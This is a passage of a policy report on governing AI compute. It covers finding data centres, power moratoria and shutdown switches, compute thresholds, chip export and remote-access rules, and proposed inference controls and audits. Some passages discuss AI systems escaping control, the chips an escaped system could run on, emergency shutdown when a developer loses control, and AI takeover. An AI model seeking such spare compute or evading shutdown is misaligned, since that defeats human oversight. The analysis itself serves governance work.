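Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that an analyst searching for a data centre often starts with a news story that names only a county, then looks through satellite images for freshly cleared land. In Madison County, Mississippi, analysts found a clearing with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Warehouses and factories can look similar from above, but an AI data centre usually has rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

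Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can draw:

power for the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power for the whole site = power for the computers × 1.2 to 1.4

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers corresponds to a capacity of about 212 megawatts. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts misidentified the type of cooling equipment and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

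Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a finished building is in use. The utility that supplies the site knows how much electricity it uses. It might also be able to tell whether the site runs AI servers, since the IEA reports that their load repeatedly swings by more than half of capacity within a second. Operators are installing batteries to smooth out these swings, which would hide the pattern.

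Some large sites are still hard to assess. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Outsiders also often can't tell which developer is renting a site. But the half of the world's compute that Epoch AI doesn't cover is not necessarily hidden, because the group concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later and relies mostly on public sources. A government with access to utilities' records could find much more, at least in its own territory.

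### From a gaming card to a campus

The table compares hardware of different sizes with the average American home, which uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts on average. The H100 figures include some networking and storage but not cooling.

| Hardware | Power | Equivalent in homes | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 0.6 kW | Half a home | Nothing |
| 16 H100s | 22 kW | 18 | Nothing outside the building |
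| 2,900 H100s | 4 MW | 3,300 | The utility's records |
| 29,000 H100s | 40 MW | 33,000 | The utility's records, permits, and satellite images if somebody looks in the right place |
| A large campus | 1 GW | 830,000 | All of these, and usually the news |

A data centre probably becomes hard to distinguish from other large buildings once its power draw falls to somewhere between 1 and 10 megawatts. A big hospital or office tower can draw a few megawatts, so a utility would have little reason to question a customer of that size, and a satellite image would show an ordinary building. A much smaller cluster of sixteen H100s gives off about as much heat as one household gas boiler.

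A lot of AI fits below that level. The 2,900 H100s in the table could complete a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kimi K2.5, which matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, would have needed about 1,700 H100s and 2.3 megawatts to train in the same time. The hardware to read a whole population's messages, at about 9 megawatts, is close to the upper end. Energy controls can therefore reach the largest training runs and very large workforces of AI agents, but they are unlikely to catch anything much smaller unless an inspector visits the building.

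### Permits, grid connections and moratoria

There are four main ways to use energy as a control.

| Control | Who holds it | How fast it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and grid connections | Local and state governments, utilities | Months to years, for new or expanding sites | Data centres of every kind |
| Moratoria | Governors, legislatures, city councils | At once for new projects, never for running ones | Usually every data centre above a size limit |
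| Cut-off in a power emergency | Grid operators and utilities | Minutes | Everything the site does |
| Shutdown in an AI emergency | The site's operator, or a government with the legal authority | Minutes if the operator cooperates | Chatbots, recommendation systems, possibly ordinary cloud services |

The first control mainly delays projects. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, a little more than 5% of its lifetime value. A loss of that size would justify moving the project to another state, but hardly abandoning it. Permits could do more for safety if they came with conditions, such as a requirement to report what the chips are used for. However, the officials who issue permits are experts in air, water and wiring, so they would need help from someone who understands AI.

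New York adopted the first statewide data centre moratorium in July 2026. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose statewide data center moratorium* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul's order places a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre projects were then waiting for a grid connection in the state. Developers won't build all of them, but the total is more than half the capacity of the 96 sites Epoch AI tracks.

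Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide freeze on data centres, covering those above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that Mills would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. By June, 14 states had considered a moratorium or were considering one. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* mentions two city measures, a nine-month freeze in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and a referendum in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that gave residents a vote on large projects with tax benefits.

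The public objections to data centres are mostly about electricity bills, the environment and secrecy, and have little to do with dangerous AI. The measures may therefore end once those concerns are resolved. A state that froze construction to protect household bills has no reason to continue the freeze once developers pay for their own power lines.

The size limits are also a poor match for the danger. The 29,000 H100s that could train the 10^26 FLOP example model draw 40 megawatts, or 48 to 56 with cooling, so whether New York's pause covers them depends on how efficient the cooling is. Newer chips need less power for the same computation. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by computing power, uses only about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the same training run would draw 30 to 35 megawatts with cooling, which is clearly below New York's limit but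 would have been above Maine's.

A fixed limit in megawatts also gets looser every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site doubles only every 10 months, compared with every 7 for computing power:

computing power: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

electrical power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year

computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

A 50-megawatt site built two years from now could therefore do about twice as much computing as one built today.

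### Switching off a running data centre

Permits and moratoria have no effect on chips that are already running. Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 law that covers new customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when a power shortage would otherwise black out homes. This authority is useful in Texas because the state has 14 of the sites Epoch AI tracks, more than any other.

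The law shows that operators can tolerate a remote switch, and such switches may spread for commercial reasons. Ostrovsky notes that data centres could free up 76 gigawatts of American grid capacity by cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of use, at times of peak demand. If utilities offer faster connections to sites that agree to such cuts, many more data centres will have the necessary equipment and some practice in using it.

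But cutting a data centre off from the grid may not turn it off. Backup generators can often run the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. The Texas law even allows the grid operator to tell sites to switch to their own generators, because the law's purpose is to save electricity for others. An authority that wanted to stop the computing would have to order the data centre's operator to stop it, or cut off the generators' fuel as well as the grid supply. It would also need a different legal basis, since the Texas law applies to power shortages and not to anything an AI system might do.

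If a government did want to stop AI systems because they had escaped control, the concentration of ownership would help. Orders to five American companies would reach 71% of the world's AI compute, though some of it is in other countries whose governments might object. The remaining 29% was about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the earlier estimates, that is enough to run between 1 million and 15 million copies of the example model, depending on how much the copies have to read. A shutdown by the five companies would therefore leave plenty of chips for an escaped system to run on, if it could get access to them.

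A narrower order that stopped only one company's models would do less damage, but officials would need to know where those models run. Epoch AI points out that the arrangements between developers and cloud companies are often secret. A developer can switch off its own model much more precisely, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable. Cutting the power makes sense mainly as a last resort, when the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its systems.

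Cutting power to data centres would also be hard to rehearse. A rehearsal could disrupt ChatGPT, which has about a billion weekly users, and advertising at Google and Meta, which runs on the same kinds of chips as their AI models. Losing several gigawatts of demand at once could destabilise the grid, so utilities would probably have to switch sites off in stages. Officials would have to weigh these disruptions against evidence of danger that might be unclear, and they might well wait too long.

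### Ways around a limit on power

A company can most easily avoid a local limit by doing the work somewhere else. OpenAI rents chips from at least five cloud companies, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. If one site closes, its users' requests can go to another. Other sites may have little spare capacity, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only three- to fourfold. A shortage would mean slower service or higher prices for ordinary users, but it need not affect work the company considers essential, such as its own AI research.

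Developers can also split training among linked sites. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than the largest American power plant can supply, uses 23 sites. Each would be next to an eastern US gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect them.

The run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4's. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, and the sites would exchange updates after every batch of 1.1 billion tokens:

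number of batches: 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million

time for each batch: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

sending one update: 72 × 10^12 × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits a second) ≈ 0.19 seconds

travel time in the fibre: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.02 seconds

Each exchange takes about a fifth of a second, so the run takes at most 5% longer even if computing stops during exchanges. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

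Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power. But the calculation is convincing evidence that developers could get around local limits, since a developer refused by one state can add a site in another. A national limit on total power would still apply to the whole network. Splitting up a facility is much less useful for hiding it, because keeping every site below New York's 50-megawatt threshold would take more than 200 sites, each with its own permits and grid connection.

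Operators can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. SpaceXAI, then still called xAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, while a large grid connection can take more than four years. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. On-site power won't suit every operator, because a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and turbines are in short supply after orders rose 70% in 2025. Turbines also make a site easier to find. They need their own air-quality permits, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, spiked in neighbourhoods near the Memphis site after the turbines arrived.

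Developers could also build abroad. The fifth-largest known AI data centre by power, at 473 megawatts, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It shows that a country outside the two leading AI powers can host a very large site, though it doesn't prove that American restrictions drive projects overseas, since cheap land or nearby customers could also explain the location. A developer that moved there would escape the American regulators who might have inspected it, so a strict limit in the United States could reduce oversight without reducing the amount of computing.

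A nationwide freeze on power for AI data centres would be harder to avoid and would considerably slow the growth of computing. If hardware continued to improve at the recent rate, computing capacity would still grow by about 40% a year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in the past year. Better software would add to that, since the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. The freeze would apply equally to drug discovery, advertising and dangerous research, and companies would decide which to cut first.

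## The record of compute thresholds, chip export controls and cloud rules

Most legislators have chosen to control the models that took the most computing to train, or the customers a government trusts least, rather than cut the power to whole data centres. These laws give exact figures, so anyone can check which models and how much hardware they cover. There is much less evidence about what the laws have achieved, because their strictest parts took effect only in the second half of 2026.

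### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a systemic risk. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can ask the Commission to drop the classification if they think the model is less capable than its training compute implies.

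California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

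According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first compute threshold anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's law has no equivalent of the biological threshold.

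| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | US Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models |
| Main duties | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Publish safety information, report incidents | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
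| Fine-tuning | Counts towards the total; a new developer takes on duties only above a third of the original compute | Counts towards the total | No specific rule |
| Inference by users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Didn't count |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | No duties | No duties |

### Models that the thresholds miss

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is above both thresholds now in force and that GPT-5 is above only the EU's. Kimi K2.5 is below both, although it matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index.

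None of these laws counts the inference that users run, but the EU and California count some of the inference that developers run. *Beyond Training* is therefore only partly right to describe all the laws as silent on inference. The EU counts computing that a developer does before release to improve a model, including generating synthetic training data. California counts reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. Both laws would therefore count inference that a developer used on a large scale to produce better training examples, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero.

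They would not count long reasoning after release, the gap Ord pointed out. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. By Ord's rule of thumb, the second model would need about 700 times its normal inference. *Beyond Training* also lists three other ways around a threshold, which it takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

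Under the EU's rule on fine-tuning, somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 10^26 FLOP example model, a third of the compute would cost about $130 million at the 2024 price, while removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat cost $200. The Commission chose a high limit so that thousands of ordinary businesses could adapt models without legal trouble, which seems right for most of them. But the limit also exempts nearly everyone who might turn a safe open-weight model into a dangerous one.

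Distillation also falls far below the EU's compute threshold. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's answers would use about a ten-thousandth of that amount, even if a regulator also counted the computing R1 needs to write the answers.

Unlike California, the EU can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk however little computing went into it. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, the number of users and whether the model handles inputs such as biological sequences. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for models that run AI agents.

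Designation could subject Kimi K2.5 or a very capable 30-billion-parameter model to the full set of duties. It probably could not apply to a specialised tool like AlphaFold, because it covers only general-purpose models. It also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Using this power well would take a lot of testing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size might keep up with a dozen large developers, but it could examine only a tiny fraction of the open-weight models in circulation, of which Puri found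 over 5,000 on a single leaderboard.

### Whether training compute is the right thing to measure

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Her reasons, according to *Beyond Training*, are that more training compute does not reliably mean more risk and that the relationship between the two keeps changing. Thresholds also don't account for how much a model can gain from the way people use it. Kimi K2.5 is good evidence for Hooker's view, since it matches Grok 4 with far less training compute.

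The usual reply, set out at length in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, is that a threshold is only a first filter, used to select models for tests that show how dangerous they are. Training compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and an inspector can check it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

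Some evidence suggests that the largest models should be examined even if nobody expects them to be dangerous. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but the ability improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics think such jumps come partly from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The article replies that complete success is often what matters, which seems right for tasks such as breaking into a network.

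The defense that compute thresholds are only a first filter works well against the complaint that they catch harmless models, because a developer can contest the classification and unnecessary testing costs little compared with a frontier training run. It is weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because no one looks more closely at a model that the filter has let through. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold partly addresses this problem, but California's law has no equivalent.

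Keeping the threshold up to date is harder than it sounds. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when technology changes, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. The article cites research that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every nine months. In the 30 months since the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, that would give:

10^25 ÷ 2^(30/9) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

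To keep covering models as capable as those it was meant to cover in 2024, the EU would have to lower its threshold about tenfold. But a threshold meant for the most advanced models would have to rise, because frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the same period. The Commission defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which implies raising the threshold. That makes sense for dangers that depend on having better AI than everyone else, but it is poorly suited to biological weapons, because a model that could help make one in 2024 remains just as helpful after more advanced models appear.

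### How Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

American export controls apply to hardware, so they have never depended on what a model can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, revised the first set, from October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 a supplier has also needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, after changes to other rules had left it in doubt (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

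BIS issued opinions in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Those opinions were presumably reasonable when customers ran ordinary software, but they meant that a Chinese company could legally rent a restricted chip as long as the chip stayed in another country.

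Some firms made a business of renting chips to Chinese companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants. A rented chip is as useful as an owned one for training or running a model, except that someone else can switch it off.

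In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule would also have restricted the export of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only closed ones, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the rule.

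In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls on direct sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 and similar or weaker chips. They had previously been expected to refuse. The same month, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the rental gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The administration later issued its own rule to address that gap.

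### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the supplier knows that the data centre will give a "significant volume of computing power" to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Officials decide each application on its merits.

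The duty also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future purchases.

Compute thresholds cover only training, but this rule explicitly addresses inference too. Its stated purpose is to keep certain chips from reaching a scale useful for "training or running of advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new official term for AI.

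The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to others. American companies are exempt if BIS receives the required reports each month (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

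How much computing is "significant" matters most for small and scattered operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with:

one H100: 989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

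That many chips draw about a megawatt. At 40% of peak speed, they could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in a little over seven months. They could run between 1,400 and 24,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, depending on how much input each copy had to process. Under the remote-access rule, none of this would require a licence.

BIS anticipated that customers might divide their work among several sites. Data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole count as one, so a training run spread across ten sites probably falls under the rule. Separate copies of a model are harder to cover because they don't need to exchange anything. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated suppliers. BIS expects suppliers to investigate their customers thoroughly, but each would see only its own part of the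 work.

Two exceptions could also weaken the rule. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media need no licence because they are considered less of a threat. They run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre could claim the exemption and then use the chips for something else. The rule also covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to restrict Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States.

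### Enforcement

Many chips have reached China despite the export controls. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled in through 2025 provide about a third as much AI compute as those officially sold there since 2022. The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement was delayed partly for political reasons. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after NVIDIA's top lawyer contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department then left Megaspeed off its list of restricted foreign companies for months, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted action.

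That changed in November, when NVIDIA's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list.

The remote-access rule came out of the same dispute. In an unusual statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. Because Commerce is also responsible for enforcing the rule, it may not do so vigorously.

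Listed companies can also still buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to listed companies' affiliates to prevent this, but it suspended the rule within two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Whether the controls slow China down

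Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, compared two courses the United States might take. Under strict enforcement, the government would stop smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraw the H200 licences. American compute would then reach 12 times what Chinese firms can use in 2027, instead of 6 times. Under a more transactional approach, Chinese customers would rent from large American cloud companies, and the American lead would peak at 7 times in 2027. By 2030, much would depend on how well China's own chip industry does.

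| American lead in compute in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that whoever is ahead at that point could gain a decisive lead. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others reply that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology.

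Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the second argument. If Huang is entirely right about the effect on Chinese industry, and chipmaking there succeeds because of strict controls but would otherwise have grown slowly, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold either way. Strict controls also give a larger lead in the years before that. However, the scenarios end in 2030, and after that a China with a large chip industry of its own would be largely beyond the reach of American export rules.

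China's government is also trying to do without American chips, which weakens the hope of keeping China dependent on them. Rhodium expects this effort to continue whatever Washington decides. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Fear of retaliation is one reason Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two courses.

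The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by only about four months on Epoch AI's most lenient measure. A shortage of chips may do little to hold back good engineers. But Chinese developers were also able to rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones during those years, so the effect of well-enforced controls is still unknown.

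Two countries can differ widely in compute while their best models are close in quality. A country with a seventh of the chips can still train one very good model, but it will have trouble running as many copies of it or as many experiments.

### What the rules reach in each scenario

Chip and cloud rules have no effect on someone who needs only one copy of a model for advice on a pathogen or for one serious intrusion. The 16 H100s that can run a trillion-parameter model are about a fiftieth of the amount that triggers the remote-access rule, and the rule does not cover hardware like a pair of Mac Studios. Compute thresholds can act earlier, because they make developers test their largest models, and the EU also requires developers to protect those models against theft. But Kimi K2.5 was below both thresholds, and anyone can download it. A small recognition model for an autonomous weapon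 is below even the EU's 10^23 figure, and the AI Act also exempts military systems.

The controls came too late to stop China from acquiring enough chips for mass surveillance. It has bought roughly 2 million H100-equivalents since 2022, about 300 times the 6,600 needed to read the messages of 340 million people. The controls might still hinder a smaller state under an arms embargo, such as Belarus. If Belarus tried to rent 6,600 of these chips from one data centre abroad, it would exceed the limit almost nine times over, and the supplier would need a licence.

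The rules most affect a foreign group that wants a large AI workforce. Running 97,000 copies of the example model takes 29,000 chips, which is 38 times the limit, and hiding that many among small suppliers would take about 40 separate contracts. An American company that runs the same workforce on its own chips in the United States needs no licence, however many jobs the copies take over.

The rules are least clear for AI research inside a company. The EU's duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market, which the Commission defines to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory could argue that a model it uses only to design the next model meets neither condition, although *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that finds the exceptions for internal use narrow. California's law is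 clearer because it requires the largest developers to report the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but it does not limit how much research those models do.

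## Assessments of proposed controls on inference

Most rules now in force apply when a company trains a model or buys chips, and they have little effect on how people later use the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to control that use, from identity checks at cloud companies to international inspections. Nobody has tried any of them in full, so the evidence consists of feasibility studies of whether the technology exists, whom the controls would stop and what they would cost.

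### How much of the technology exists

The broadest of these studies is *Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published in September 2026. It covers twenty mechanisms. Six monitor inference, for example by counting the tokens each customer uses. Seven verify claims about inference, for example with a signed record of each tool an AI agent has used. The other seven enforce rules by filtering answers, limiting the number of requests or cutting off a customer.

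Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty controls rely on technology already in commercial use. Two more could be ready in two or three years, including attestation, in which a protected part of a processor produces cryptographic proof of which model it ran. Another two need perhaps five to ten years of research. One of these is mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, which takes far too much computing for today's largest models. The last control, metering the electricity each request uses, is speculative.

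Commercial use is weak evidence that a control would suit a regulator. AI companies count tokens to bill customers and limit requests to ration scarce chips. A regulator would need records that an outsider can check, and few of the fifteen provide them.

*Beyond Training* also rates each mechanism on which opponents it would stop. Ansari considered four kinds of opponent (the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, a user, and someone who retrains it), each at three levels of skill and resources. The results for users and for a state that runs the model itself illustrate the pattern in these ratings.

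| Opponent | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| State that runs the model | 0 |

Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms against twelve opponents, which makes 240 combinations. In 86 of them the mechanism has no bearing on the opponent, and Ansari rated 38 of the other 154 adequate, about a quarter. Fifteen of the mechanisms have technology in commercial use, but one of these, logs of the sources a model cites, is not adequate against any of the opponents. Almost all of the mechanisms work only if the operator is honest. A state with its own servers controls the meter, the filter and the off switch, so only three mechanisms offer even partial protection against it.

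These numbers come from one person's review of product documentation, not from experiments. Ansari searched the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon for keywords and didn't read them in full (Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages). A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Their agreement score was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Nobody rechecked the ratings of how the mechanisms would fare against opponents. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight. The zero for states is more reliable because it follows from who controls the hardware, not from a fine judgement.

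Ansari's ratings apply to models that people use through a commercial service. Somebody who runs a downloaded model at home has no service provider, so nobody can count tokens, check identities or filter answers. *Beyond Training* concludes that only control of the chips could reach such a user. Controls on commercial services can still protect against the abilities of the newest closed models, but only until an open model matches them, which has recently taken about six or seven months.

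### Identity checks on cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where they help to prevent money laundering. According to *Beyond Training*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require companies that rent out computing for advanced AI to follow them. Heim and other colleagues later described four jobs that a cloud company could do for a regulator: keep models secure, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules.

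This suits training well. The 10^26 FLOP example run has one customer, who rents 29,000 chips for 100 days and pays about $390 million. A cloud company can afford to spend weeks investigating that customer. Now suppose the same amount of computing goes to answering requests of 10,000 tokens each:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 3 × 10^11 × 10^4) ≈ 1.7 × 10^10

That is 17 billion requests, many of them sent by software, at about two cents each, which is too little to pay for investigating the senders.

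AI companies use a cheaper control, tying requests to an account and raising the account's limits as it spends more. These limits can constrain a large workforce of AI agents, but not a model advising one person. According to *Beyond Training*, in May 2026 Anthropic let accounts on its lowest tier send 30,000 tokens a minute, or about 43 million a day. That is nearly 200 times the estimated 230,000 a day that a novice used in the 2025 biology trial. The highest standard limit was 10 million input tokens a minute, whereas the 97,000 copies in the earlier example would write about 290 million tokens a minute and read even more.

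A company has to look at what people ask to notice somebody who wants advice on a pathogen. Filters and automatic monitoring do this now, but they reduce privacy. Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use the most capable Anthropic models on its cloud. *Beyond Training* compares a legal duty to monitor users in this way to the surveillance of communications, and finds it unclear whether existing privacy law would allow enough monitoring to be effective. A company that rents out bare chips usually knows the size of the rental but not the content of the conversations, so it could detect a large AI workforce but would probably miss a model giving advice on a pathogen.

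Such a system also takes a long time to build, as it did in banking. The international rules against money laundering developed over thirty years and now apply in more than 200 jurisdictions. Officials adjust the amounts that trigger a report, and national agencies share information about customers who operate across borders. Cloud rules would need similar information sharing, and their thresholds would need adjusting because a fixed number of chips, such as the roughly 760 H100s in the American remote-access rule, will run more capable models every year.

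### Audits of how AI companies use their chips

An identity check is no help when a company uses its own chips to speed up its own research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, has proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they use their computing and let outsiders audit the figures. Larsen and Dean describe four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which data it used.
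2. It sorts the jobs into serving customers, safeguards, research that makes AI more capable, other research, and idle time. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability research.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

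A cap on the share of computing used for capability research could then follow. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15% from January 2027. In their hypothetical example, a company lowers this share from 66% to 20% and uses most of the freed computing to serve customers. They roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they say is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

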